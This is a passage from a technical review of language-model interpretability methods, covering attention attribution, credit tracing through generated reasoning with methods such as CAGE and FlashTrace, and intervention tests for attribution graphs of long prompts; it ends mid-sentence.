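ACC++ also gave smaller graphs on tasks about gendered pronouns and numbers greater than a given one. The last column shows how often a language model's description of a signal fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text. This is a fairly easy test, but more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, failed it.

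The signals can reveal differences that a list of heads would not show. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the recipient's name whether it comes first or second in the opening phrase. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When it comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

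ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal, so its graphs lack the part that transcoder graphs handle best. The threshold also comes from a rule of thumb. All three tasks use short prompts, and long prompts may be harder because the method starts from individual strong attention weights. If a head spreads its attention over a thousand positions, the weight on each may fall below the threshold.

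In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) introduce UNPACK, which passes credit from the output logit back through attention and MLP layers to the input tokens in a single backward calculation. They treat both kinds of layer as lookups, in which keys determine what the layer selects and values determine what it adds to the residual stream. At each attention head, UNPACK can follow the query, the key and the value, so the paths show whether a component affected where the head attended or what it moved. Like ACC++, it needs one forward pass and no training.

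On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK gave the correct name more credit than any other token for 97% of them. A version that followed only the keys did so for 21%. In Pythia models, the full version succeeded on 76% of prompts in the 160-million-parameter model and on all prompts in the four models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Copying alone could explain these results, since the correct name appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the wrong name, which the model should suppress because it appears twice. In GPT-2 small, the first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit for producing that name and the second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second mention's position received 23.9% of the credit for producing that same name. The method therefore detects the suppression as well as the copying.

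Chen and colleagues give queries, keys and values a fixed weight of one third each, so the split between them can't show whether the choice of position mattered more than the content. By their count, the number of scores to compute grows in proportion to prompt length and to the square of the number of layers. The number of paths grows much faster with depth, so UNPACK drops weak paths and stores only the strongest 2,000 when tracing from a chosen component. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on the indirect-object task.

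### Making attention sparse

All of these methods would be easier to use if fewer heads and positions were involved. One approach keeps the model but replaces its attention layers with sparse, more interpretable units, as transcoders do for MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined units of this kind, called Lorsa, with transcoders in a two-layer model. The resulting graph showed how the model repeats an earlier sequence, including which feature pairs contributed to the attention, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has similar graphs for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs have separate nodes for attention and list the query and key features that contributed most to each one, but the page doesn't include measurements of accuracy or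 graph size.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head, which either lets the attention through or blocks it completely. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau ,$$

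where $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The results for two models were:

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Attention links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |

The increases in loss are small. At the target, the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo, on geometric average.

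Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs for the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, using cross-layer transcoders trained on each. Across ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times as many query-key position pairs and 3.4 times as many heads in the original model as in the sparse one. Computing attributions for the sparse model took minutes per graph instead of hours, because the software can skip every closed gate. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

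These reductions concern the attention behind each edge. Draye and colleagues don't report how many edges between positions the graphs contain, so it isn't clear how much smaller a long prompt's graph would be. They also didn't build attribution graphs for OLMo, because training cross-layer transcoders for it would have taken too much compute.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. Fine-tuning takes compute, and the resulting graph explains the sparse fine-tuned model, which may reach the same answer as the original through a different computation. The graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model.

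Because the training sequences were short, it is unclear how well the method works on long prompts. A 512-token text has 131,328 possible links per head. If 0.44% of them are active, each head has about 580 active links, or roughly one per token. At 2,000 tokens, the same percentage would give each head about 8,800 active links, or more than four per token. The percentage would have to fall as the text gets longer to keep the number of active links per token constant.

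## Tracing an answer back through text the model has generated

Attention can carry information directly from the prompt to the answer. But when a model reasons in writing before it answers, much of the information passes through the text it writes, and a single attribution graph can't trace that information all the way back to the prompt.

### The break at each sampled token

Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 12 eggs, and that Maria buys 3 boxes and breaks 4 eggs. The model writes "She starts with 36 eggs and ends up with 32. The answer is 32." If each number is one token, a graph for the final "32" will probably lead back mainly to the "32" in the previous sentence, because the model only has to copy it. The trace stops there, since token nodes have no incoming edges. To explain the earlier "32", the analyst needs a second graph, which may lead to "4" in the prompt and to the generated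 "36". A third graph, for "36", may lead to "3" and "12" in the prompt.

Sampling breaks the trace back through generated text. The sampler picks one token from the model's probabilities, and the model then reads that token as a new input. The token's embedding depends only on its identity, not on the computation that made it likely. A graph for a generated token such as "36" also explains only its logit. If the model gave "36" a probability of 70%, nothing inside the model explains why the sampler picked it over the alternatives.

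The graph cuts off only information that depends on which token was sampled. The model's state at the position of "36" also receives information from the prompt through attention, and a feature graph can trace that path. To see how much a graph leaves unexplained, the analyst can add up the influence of the token nodes for generated text. If these nodes account for 5% of the influence on the answer, further graphs are probably unnecessary. If they account for 60%, most of the explanation lies in the earlier generated text.

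### How generated text absorbs credit

Many attribution methods use tokens instead of features, scoring each earlier token by its effect on the output. These methods take much less compute on long texts, but they tend to attribute the answer mostly to the text the model wrote just before it.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen-3 8B follow a chain of variable assignments through a text, once answering directly and once after written reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. They also ranked the prompt tokens alone. The share of relevant tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it, so discarding the scores of generated tokens isn't enough to recover the relevant prompt tokens. However, this pilot study used only one example.

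A model's earlier output can receive attribution even when the answer is short. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured attribution on 120 general-knowledge questions, with answers of at most 16 tokens. In explanations of the next token, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

A high score for generated text can be correct. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" do help it predict "noir", but they don't explain why it wrote "noir" rather than another color. Concluding from such a score that the prompt didn't matter is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, most of the attribution for a false claim in a summary may go to the words just before it, even though a misleading passage in the source document led the model to write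 those words.

The problem also occurs across conversation turns. In an airline conversation from *Tokengeist*, an assistant tells a customer that their travel insurance will pay a full refund. The claim depends on an earlier turn in which the assistant combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record. Direct attribution gave its highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance.

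### Passing the credit on

The usual remedy is to divide the credit that a generated sentence receives among the sources of that sentence. Suppose an answer draws 0.8 of its attribution from one reasoning sentence and 0.2 from the prompt. The reasoning sentence in turn draws 0.9 from the prompt and 0.1 from itself or other text. Direct attribution gives the prompt 0.2. After one step of propagation, the prompt has

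$$0.2 + 0.8\times 0.9 = 0.92.$$

The other 0.08 has yet to be explained. If it comes from generated text, another step can pass it on.

Propagation can also change which part of the prompt looks most important. Split the prompt in this example into two sentences, A and B:

| Source | Direct share of the answer | Share of the reasoning sentence | Share of the answer after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
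| Prompt sentence A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.23 |
| Prompt sentence B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.69 |

Sentence A has three times sentence B's direct share, but propagation reverses that ratio. Scaling the direct shares to sum to 1 would still put A first, at 0.75.

### When the shares can't be multiplied

This calculation assumes that the part of the reasoning sentence that affects the answer has the same sources as the whole sentence. Suppose the model writes "Maria, who lives in Lyon, starts with 36 eggs", and half of this sentence's attribution goes to a prompt sentence about Lyon. If 0.8 of the answer's attribution goes to the reasoning sentence, the prompt sentence gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. But the answer depends only on the number 36, so the true effect of Lyon may be zero. Treating tokens as separate units reduces this problem, since "Lyon" and "36" then have separate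 sources.

Sampling is another reason multiplication can fail. Suppose deleting a prompt sentence lowers the probability of "36" from 99% to 90%. If the model always writes its most probable token, it still writes "36", so the deletion doesn't affect the answer through that token. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can change which one the model writes and everything after it.

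Effects may also fail to add up. If the prompt states the size of the box twice, deleting either statement may change little, so a method that deletes one sentence at a time gives both almost no credit. Scaling the scores to sum to 1 then gives their credit to other sentences.

*Tokengeist* traces an answer back through earlier turns without multiplying shares. It finds up to three earlier turns with the highest scores, repeats the search from each assistant turn among them, and stops at user and system messages. When it reaches a tool's output, it continues from the assistant turn that called the tool. After the search, it keeps only links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn. The result is a set of paths back to the original sources, without a total share for each.

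On TauBench, a set of airline and retail conversations, this procedure raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and the two strongest scoring methods. But language models produced the reference paths, and people reviewed only samples of them. The figures therefore measure agreement with plausible paths, which may differ from what the model used.

### CAGE

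*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, which applies the multiplication to a whole generated text. The paper calls the result an "attribution graph", which may be confusing because the nodes are tokens or sentences rather than features or anything else inside the model. An edge shows how strongly one piece of text affected a later one, but not what computation produced the effect.

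CAGE takes a prompt, the text the model generated from it, and the part of that text to explain. It also needs a base method, which can be any existing technique for scoring the effect of earlier text on the next token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the base method to score the effect of all earlier units, including generated ones, on each generated unit. This gives a table of raw scores $S_{i,j}$ for the effect of unit $j$ on unit $i$.
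2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the shares for each generated unit add up to 1.
4. Add up the effects over all paths, and report the totals for the prompt.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\max(S_{i,j},0)}{\sum_k \max(S_{i,k},0)}, \qquad Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots .$$

This is the same sum over paths that gives a node's influence in a feature graph. To explain several sentences at once, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$, so each sentence has the same weight. If one of these sentences depends on an earlier one, the prompt text behind the earlier sentence gets credit through both.

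Because of the normalisation, the prompt's total credit for each explained unit is always 1. The first generated unit can draw only on the prompt, and every later unit draws only on the prompt and earlier units, so all credit ends up in the prompt. The total would be 1 even if the model had recalled the answer from its training and ignored most of the prompt, so only the way credit is divided among prompt sentences is informative.

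Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three kinds of task:

- Facts: repeat three of nine Wikipedia claims, where the explanation covers two of the three.
- Math: solve a word problem with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones.
- MorehopQA: answer a question that takes several steps of reasoning over a longer text.

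The experiments compared CAGE with its five base methods used directly, which add up each explained sentence's prompt scores and ignore the effects of generated text. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how the prediction changes. ReAGent does the same but uses another model's suggestions as the replacement. Context length probing also perturbs sentences but measures the change over the whole vocabulary. The other two methods are integrated gradients and a version of it that multiplies the scores by attention weights.

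On the Math task, coverage is the fraction of relevant prompt sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Averaged over the four models, the reported scores are:

| Base method | Used directly | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
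| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Walker and Ewetz report an average coverage gain of 40%, but most of it comes from the two methods that started lowest. With CAGE, all five methods reach similar coverage, and each still misses more than half of the relevant sentences by this measure.

Another test measured faithfulness, meaning how well the scores predict the model's behaviour. Prompt sentences were removed in order of credit, highest first, and the probability of the original output was plotted as they were removed. RISE is the area under this curve, and MAS adds a penalty if the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the drops in probability. Lower values are better for both. CAGE had the better average in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16% depending on the task and models. Some gains were very small, such as a drop in RISE from 0.185 to 0.184.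 The largest gain on MorehopQA lowered RISE from 0.305 to 0.230.

Keeping negative scores can make credits cancel or change sign along a path, and without row normalisation credits can grow out of control. In a test with 100 inputs, a perturbation-based version for Qwen 3 8B scored 0.186 on RISE (lower is better) with negative scores removed and rows normalised, 0.212 without normalisation, and 0.214 without either rule. The rules mattered less for attention × integrated gradients, which did slightly better without normalisation (0.346) than with it (0.351). Removing negative scores also means that a prompt sentence that made the model's answer less likely disappears from the explanation.

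### FlashTrace

CAGE needs scores for every generated unit, which takes a lot of compute when the units are tokens and the text is long. Pan and colleagues start from this problem. Explaining $M$ output tokens one at a time over a context of $N$ tokens takes on the order of $M \times N$ operations. With 5,000 generated tokens and a context of 5,100, that is 25.5 million pairs of tokens. In every layer, each pair requires arithmetic on a vector with thousands of entries.

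Their method, FlashTrace, treats all the target tokens as a single target. It builds on earlier work that scores a contribution $\mathbf{z}$ to a vector $\mathbf{y}$ by how much smaller $\mathbf{y}$ becomes without it:

$$\text{proximity}(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{y}) = \max\big(0,\; \|\mathbf{y}\|_1 - \|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{z}\|_1\big).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $\mathbf{y}$ is (3, 1) and $\mathbf{z}$ is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) scores zero because removing it would make $\mathbf{y}$ larger.

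FlashTrace first adds up the model's states over the target span and then calculates the score for the sum. In an attention head, source token $j$ sends the same vector $\mathbf{v}_j$ to every target token $i$, multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$. Its total contribution to the span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}.$$

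If three target tokens attend to a source token with weights of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the source's vector by the sum, 0.35, once instead of three times. For $M$ target tokens and $N$ source tokens, it still adds up $M \times N$ attention weights, but these are single numbers. The number of vector operations, which take more compute, grows only with $N$.

The algorithm runs the model once on the prompt, reasoning and answer. It then scores the attention contributions in every layer, along with the part of the residual stream that the layer passes on unchanged. It normalises each layer's scores and sums them over layers and heads to give one distribution over the text. This first pass explains the answer tokens, weighted equally.

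A second pass explains the reasoning. Its target is the sum of the states at the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the score it received in the first pass. If $\rho_0$ is the share that the first pass gave to the reasoning, and $\mathbf{w}^{(0)}$ and $\mathbf{w}^{(1)}$ are the scores of the prompt tokens in the two passes, the final scores are

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}^{(0)} + \rho_0\,\mathbf{w}^{(1)}.$$

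With the shares from the earlier example, the prompt again gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Pan and colleagues use one such extra pass in their main experiments. More passes are possible, and each traces back the credit still assigned to the reasoning.

When states are added up, opposite contributions at two positions can cancel, as they can with a joint target for a short answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but say they didn't see it harm their results. They also say that the proximity score measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target and isn't itself a causal effect.

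They tested FlashTrace mainly on Qwen-3 8B and repeated some tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Most tasks had 100 examples that the model answered correctly. For comparison they used perturbation, ReAGent, context length probing and two methods that trace contributions through the model's layers, IFR and AttnLRP. These baselines explained each answer token separately, and Pan and colleagues averaged the results and discarded the credit given to generated text. Integrated gradients ran out of memory on most samples. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the recovery rates included:

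| Task | FlashTrace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of 4 variable assignments | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Follow a chain of 10 variable assignments | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| Retrieve 2 facts | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Retrieve 8 facts | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several passages | 38.4% | 33.5% |

FlashTrace has its largest advantage on chains of variables and hardly helps on either retrieval task in the table. Its RISE scores were also better than IFR's on MorehopQA (0.128 against 0.146) and on competition mathematics (0.348 against 0.354), though the second difference is small.

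For a target of 5,000 generated tokens after a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five GPUs, more than 130 times faster than IFR, which took over 38 minutes. The advantage is smaller for shorter targets. On HotpotQA with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP only 2.6, although AttnLRP was much less faithful. The memory needed to store the attention patterns grows with the square of the text's length. For a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, recalculating the patterns when needed reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB but made the run 42% slower.

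The evidence for the second pass is weaker than the evidence for adding up the target tokens. On MorehopQA, Pan and colleagues varied the number of extra passes:

| Extra passes | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The FlashTrace paper reports that one extra pass significantly improves faithfulness, but these differences are tiny and RISE gets slightly worse. FlashTrace did better than IFR even without the extra pass, so most of its advantage on this task must come from something else, probably how it combines the target tokens. The test may also be insensitive to what the extra pass adds, because it measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, and the reasoning usually contains far more tokens.

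FlashTrace loses some accuracy by treating the span as one target. It scored 0.128 on RISE, where lower is better, and took 0.72 seconds per example, while a slower version that traces every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 and took 11.2 seconds. Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace works worst when many tokens each contribute a little, because it spreads the credit thinly and may rank important evidence too low. It can also give punctuation and connecting words too much credit.

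### Adding feature graphs at the decisive tokens

CAGE and FlashTrace can show that the sentence about the box size led to the answer, but not that the model multiplied 12 by 3. A feature graph might show the multiplication, but building one for each token of a long answer takes far too much compute. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest using FlashTrace to find the important parts of the text and then analysing features only there. They didn't carry this out, and nobody appears to have published a test of the full procedure, so what follows is a proposal:

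1. Trace the answer back through the generated text with a token-level method, and select the few reasoning sentences with the most credit.
2. In each selected sentence, find the tokens where a plausible alternative would have changed the substance, such as "36" in the egg problem.
3. Build a feature graph for each of these tokens.
4. Connect the graphs. Where one graph ends at a generated token, continue with the graph that has this token as its target.

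For a reasoning text of 500 tokens, this might take three or four feature graphs where a complete account would need 500.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) offers another option for the first step. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or other unit at a time and measures how the probability of every later unit changes. With 10 prompt sentences and 40 generated ones, scoring every pair takes 51 runs of the model, one for each deleted sentence and one on the full text. AttriCoT needs only the model's output probabilities, and it keeps negative effects. But it leaves the other sentences unchanged, so an effect that passes through the reasoning still has to be added up along the chain.

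Some published work comes close to the second half of the procedure. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a transcoder graph for every reasoning step, without first selecting the steps that matter for the answer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* includes a graph for one chosen token, "Wait", in a reasoning text. Shen and colleagues select tokens before building their graphs, but they select them separately within each sentence and not by the tokens' effect on the final answer.

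Connecting feature graphs relies on the same multiplication as CAGE, so the unexplained share of the influence grows quickly with each added graph. If three graphs in a chain each have a replacement score of 0.6, at most about 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22 of the influence can be followed through features from the answer back to the prompt along that chain. CAGE's totals of 1 don't show this loss, because its graph has no error nodes. The first step can also miss an important fact that has a small effect on many reasoning sentences, because none of those sentences may rank high enough for the analyst to build a graph there.

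To test the connected explanation, the analyst can change the prompt and let the model write its reasoning again. For example, changing the box size from 12 eggs to 10 changes the correct answer from 32 to 26. If the analyst left the old reasoning in place, the model would probably copy "32" from it, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the box size didn't matter.

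## Checking a graph of a long prompt

Changing the box size in the egg problem makes a good test because the analyst knows what the new answer should be. Graphs of long documents need similar tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an attribution graph as a hypothesis about the path from input to output, which becomes a finding only when an intervention confirms it. In its example, the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph for Claude's answer, "Austin", included a Texas feature. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

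Suppose a user gives a model a 2,000-token lease that requires 30 days' notice from the tenant, and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The model answers "30 days", and the graph traces "30" back to the notice clause. The check that takes the least compute is to look at the graph's error nodes, since this requires no further runs of the model.

### Where the errors are

The analyst should check how much influence the error nodes have and at which positions. In the example with scrambled spelling, errors at the input tokens hid what had activated the refusal features. Ameisen and colleagues think this happened because the text was unlike typical prompts, which a transcoder reproduces better. Long documents may contain similar passages, such as part numbers, tables or badly scanned text.

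A graph's overall replacement score can hide such a passage. The influences of input tokens and error nodes add up to 1, so the analyst can divide them by span. With invented figures for the lease:

| Span | Length in tokens | Influence of input tokens | Influence of error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice clause | 60 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Rest of the lease | 1,920 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Question | 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
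| Total | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the notice clause, which matters most here, error nodes account for 74% of the influence (0.28 / 0.38). The graph therefore shows that the clause mattered but little about how the model processed it, even though the replacement score of 0.55 may look acceptable.

The position of an error node shows where the trace stopped, which may not be where the information came from. Attention may already have moved information from the notice clause to the question, so an error node at the question can hide a contribution from the clause. If the errors cluster in an oddly formatted passage, the analyst can rewrite the passage in ordinary text, check that the model gives the same answer, and rebuild the graph.

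Another check is to run the replacement model without the stored errors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs from how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original model's predictions. The replacement score is a measure of the first kind, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the predictions match.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared the two models on its own prompts, using 50 for each stage of its task and each model size. It compared their most likely next tokens, and also their probabilities at the position where the graph starts. For the smallest model size, 600 million parameters, the two agreed on 98.7% of tokens. An analyst should repeat this comparison on the long prompt itself, because agreement on other text may not carry over.

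Errors at many positions may do more harm than errors at one. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLP layers of image models with transcoders. Replacing them all only at the token that summarises the image barely changed accuracy, but replacing them all at every token clearly lowered it. Language models may behave differently.

### Changing a feature in the original model

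Interventions test whether the original model behaves as the graph predicts. The analyst changes a feature's activation and measures the effect on later features and the output. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to any value.

With a cross-layer transcoder, the analyst has to decide in which layers to make the change, because each feature contributes to many of them. Adding the feature's decoder vectors one layer at a time during an ordinary run may count its effect twice. The change in layer 2 may already alter the output of layer 3, to which the analyst then adds the feature's layer-3 contribution as well. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

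1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, beginning where the feature starts to contribute.
3. Adjust the recorded MLP output of every layer in the range. If the activation changes from $a$ to $a'$ and $\mathbf{d}^{\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, the new output is $\mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (a'-a)\,\mathbf{d}^{\ell}$.
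4. Run the model again with these outputs fixed. The MLP layers after the range compute their outputs as usual, while the attention patterns keep their recorded values.

Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes "30". The edge from A to B has a weight of 2.0. If the analyst removes A over a range that ends at B's layer, B's input falls by about 2.0. This confirms very little, because the edge and the experiment use the same decoder vectors, encoder vector and frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects come "for free". The analyst learns more by checking whether C and the output also change, because those effects pass through the original model's MLP layers.

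The range must end before C's layer. If it extends further, the fixed MLP outputs overwrite B's effect on C, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the path doesn't exist. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, so it includes these indirect effects, but errors can build up because it encodes and decodes features repeatedly.

The most convincing interventions produce a specific new answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But the same change to the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

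Removing a feature completely is often not enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly set features to negative multiples of their original values. They also tried several layer ranges and generally used the one with the largest effect. Both choices make success more likely, so the analyst should choose the range and multiple on one version of the prompt and test the same values on others.

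### What the 2025 tests measured

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn, intervening on its own layer and the next two, and measured the effect on the features after it. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of features in the same order. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's direct edges or activation did.

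The correlation compares only the sizes of effects, because influence has no sign. It is high enough for influence to be useful in choosing which features to test, but many individual predictions could still be wrong.

A second test made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement became much worse over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

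These figures don't establish accuracy on long prompts. The average replacement and completeness scores come from 260 short sequences, and the second test changed the model at only one token position at a time. It also froze attention in both models, so it couldn't detect errors caused by shifts in attention. Testing a long span means changing many positions at once, and the effects may pass through more features before reaching the answer.

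Later work leaves this gap mostly open. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips any prompt over 550 characters. *DifFRACT* removed individual features from an image model and reports accuracy comparable to the 2025 result, but its many positions are in an image rather than a text prompt. Der and colleagues used a 12-paragraph system prompt to test whether a turn-level graph picks out the relevant paragraph, which doesn't show whether accuracy changes with length. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 tests on token-level graphs at several prompt lengths.

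### When the transcoder takes a shortcut

A transcoder can reproduce the model's outputs by a different mechanism from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a tiny model that calculates absolute values. When one example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that example, although the model treated it like any other. The feature largely disappeared when training penalised differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's. Olah calls these results very preliminary. They suggest a possible problem with leases, since standard clauses recur in many documents. A transcoder might represent a whole clause with one feature even if the model processes it part by part.

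Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a hand-built two-layer model that computes a logical function in two steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Its early features wrote the final result directly, so its graph lacked the intermediate step. The training penalty encourages this, because the penalty for one feature that contributes to $N$ layers can be only about $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty for a feature that contributes to a single layer, while the penalty for $N$ separate features would be about $N$ times as large.

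The paper also compares per-layer and cross-layer graphs for Gemma-2-2B continuing the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against them changed the continuation to "selling". This also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent features and suggests that the model had memorised the text.

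The researchers don't know Gemma's true mechanism, so they can't be certain which graph is right. An analyst who wants to know whether a model read a clause or recalled a standard version of it should build both kinds of graph, if possible, and test any step that appears in only one.

### Testing a whole span

Testing a feature that has small effects at many positions requires changing it at all of them. Suppose a feature for notice periods is active at ten tokens of the clause and adds 0.2 to the logit of "30" from each. If "30" has a probability of 99%, removing the feature at one token lowers the probability only to 98.8%. Removing it at all ten lowers the probability to 93%, assuming the other logits stay the same.

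Larger changes are more likely to disrupt the model in general, so a random control is important. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) draws its control features at random from outside all the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer as the group under test. A control for a span should also cover the same number of positions and change the model's state by a similar amount.

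The analyst should then repeat the intervention with attention recomputed. The run with frozen attention tests the graph's prediction, while the second run measures the feature's effect when attention can change in response. If the effect is small with frozen attention but large with recomputed attention, the feature probably helps determine where the model attends. If the effect is large only with frozen attention, the model may be compensating by attending to another source.

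Replacing the span with matched text tests its importance without relying on the transcoder. In the lease, the analyst can change only "30" to "60". Later positions don't shift if both numbers are the same length in tokens. An answer of "60 days" shows that the model used the number in the clause, but it doesn't show which features carried it. To test the path, the analyst can keep the original text and give the features in the clause the activations they had in the "60" version. If this has little effect but replacing the clause's complete MLP outputs in the same way changes the answer, the missing information is probably in the error nodes.

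A poor replacement can make the test uninformative. In an early version of its control experiment, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) replaced the outputs of about a thousand attention heads with values unlike those the model normally produces. Later layers then received states they don't usually receive, and the test could no longer rank sets of heads. The corrected version used averages over closely matched prompts, or values from one such prompt. Deleting the notice clause or filling it with a repeated symbol could cause a similar problem.

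### Measuring the effect on a longer answer

For an answer of several tokens, the analyst can keep the original answer in the input and measure how much its log-probability falls:

$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\log p_m - \log p'_m\right),$$

where $p_m$ and $p'_m$ are the probabilities of answer token $m$ before and after the change. This detects small effects and doesn't depend on sampling. The analyst should also look at the separate terms, because a large fall at "30" almost disappears in an average over a long answer.

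This test can underestimate effects on later tokens because the model still sees the original answer, such as the old reasoning in the egg problem. Regenerating the answer avoids this, but the intervention must stay in place at the prompt positions while the model writes the new answer.

A change in probability may not show up in a single regenerated answer, so the analyst can sample perhaps 50 answers with and without the intervention and count how many give each notice period. Answers that differ only in wording should be treated as the same.

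The comparison should use the model's original answer even if it is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's own choice, and reports agreement separately for correct and incorrect answers. Its tests use single-token answers, but the same principle applies to longer ones. If the model had misread the lease and answered "90 days", the graph should explain why it produced "90".

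### When the prompt repeats a fact

A span may have mattered even if intervening on it has no effect. Suppose the lease gives the notice period in both the clause and a summary table. An attention head gives 45% of its attention to each copy and 10% to everything else. If the analyst removes the features that attract attention to the clause, and the remaining weights grow in proportion, the table receives 45 / 55 = 82%. The total attention on copies of the number falls only from 90% to 82%, so the answer may barely change. With attention frozen, the head would still give 45% to the clause, but the clause's contribution would be lost.

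To detect this, the analyst should replace the copies separately and then together. If $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ are the falls in the original answer's log-probability, a simple measure of redundancy is

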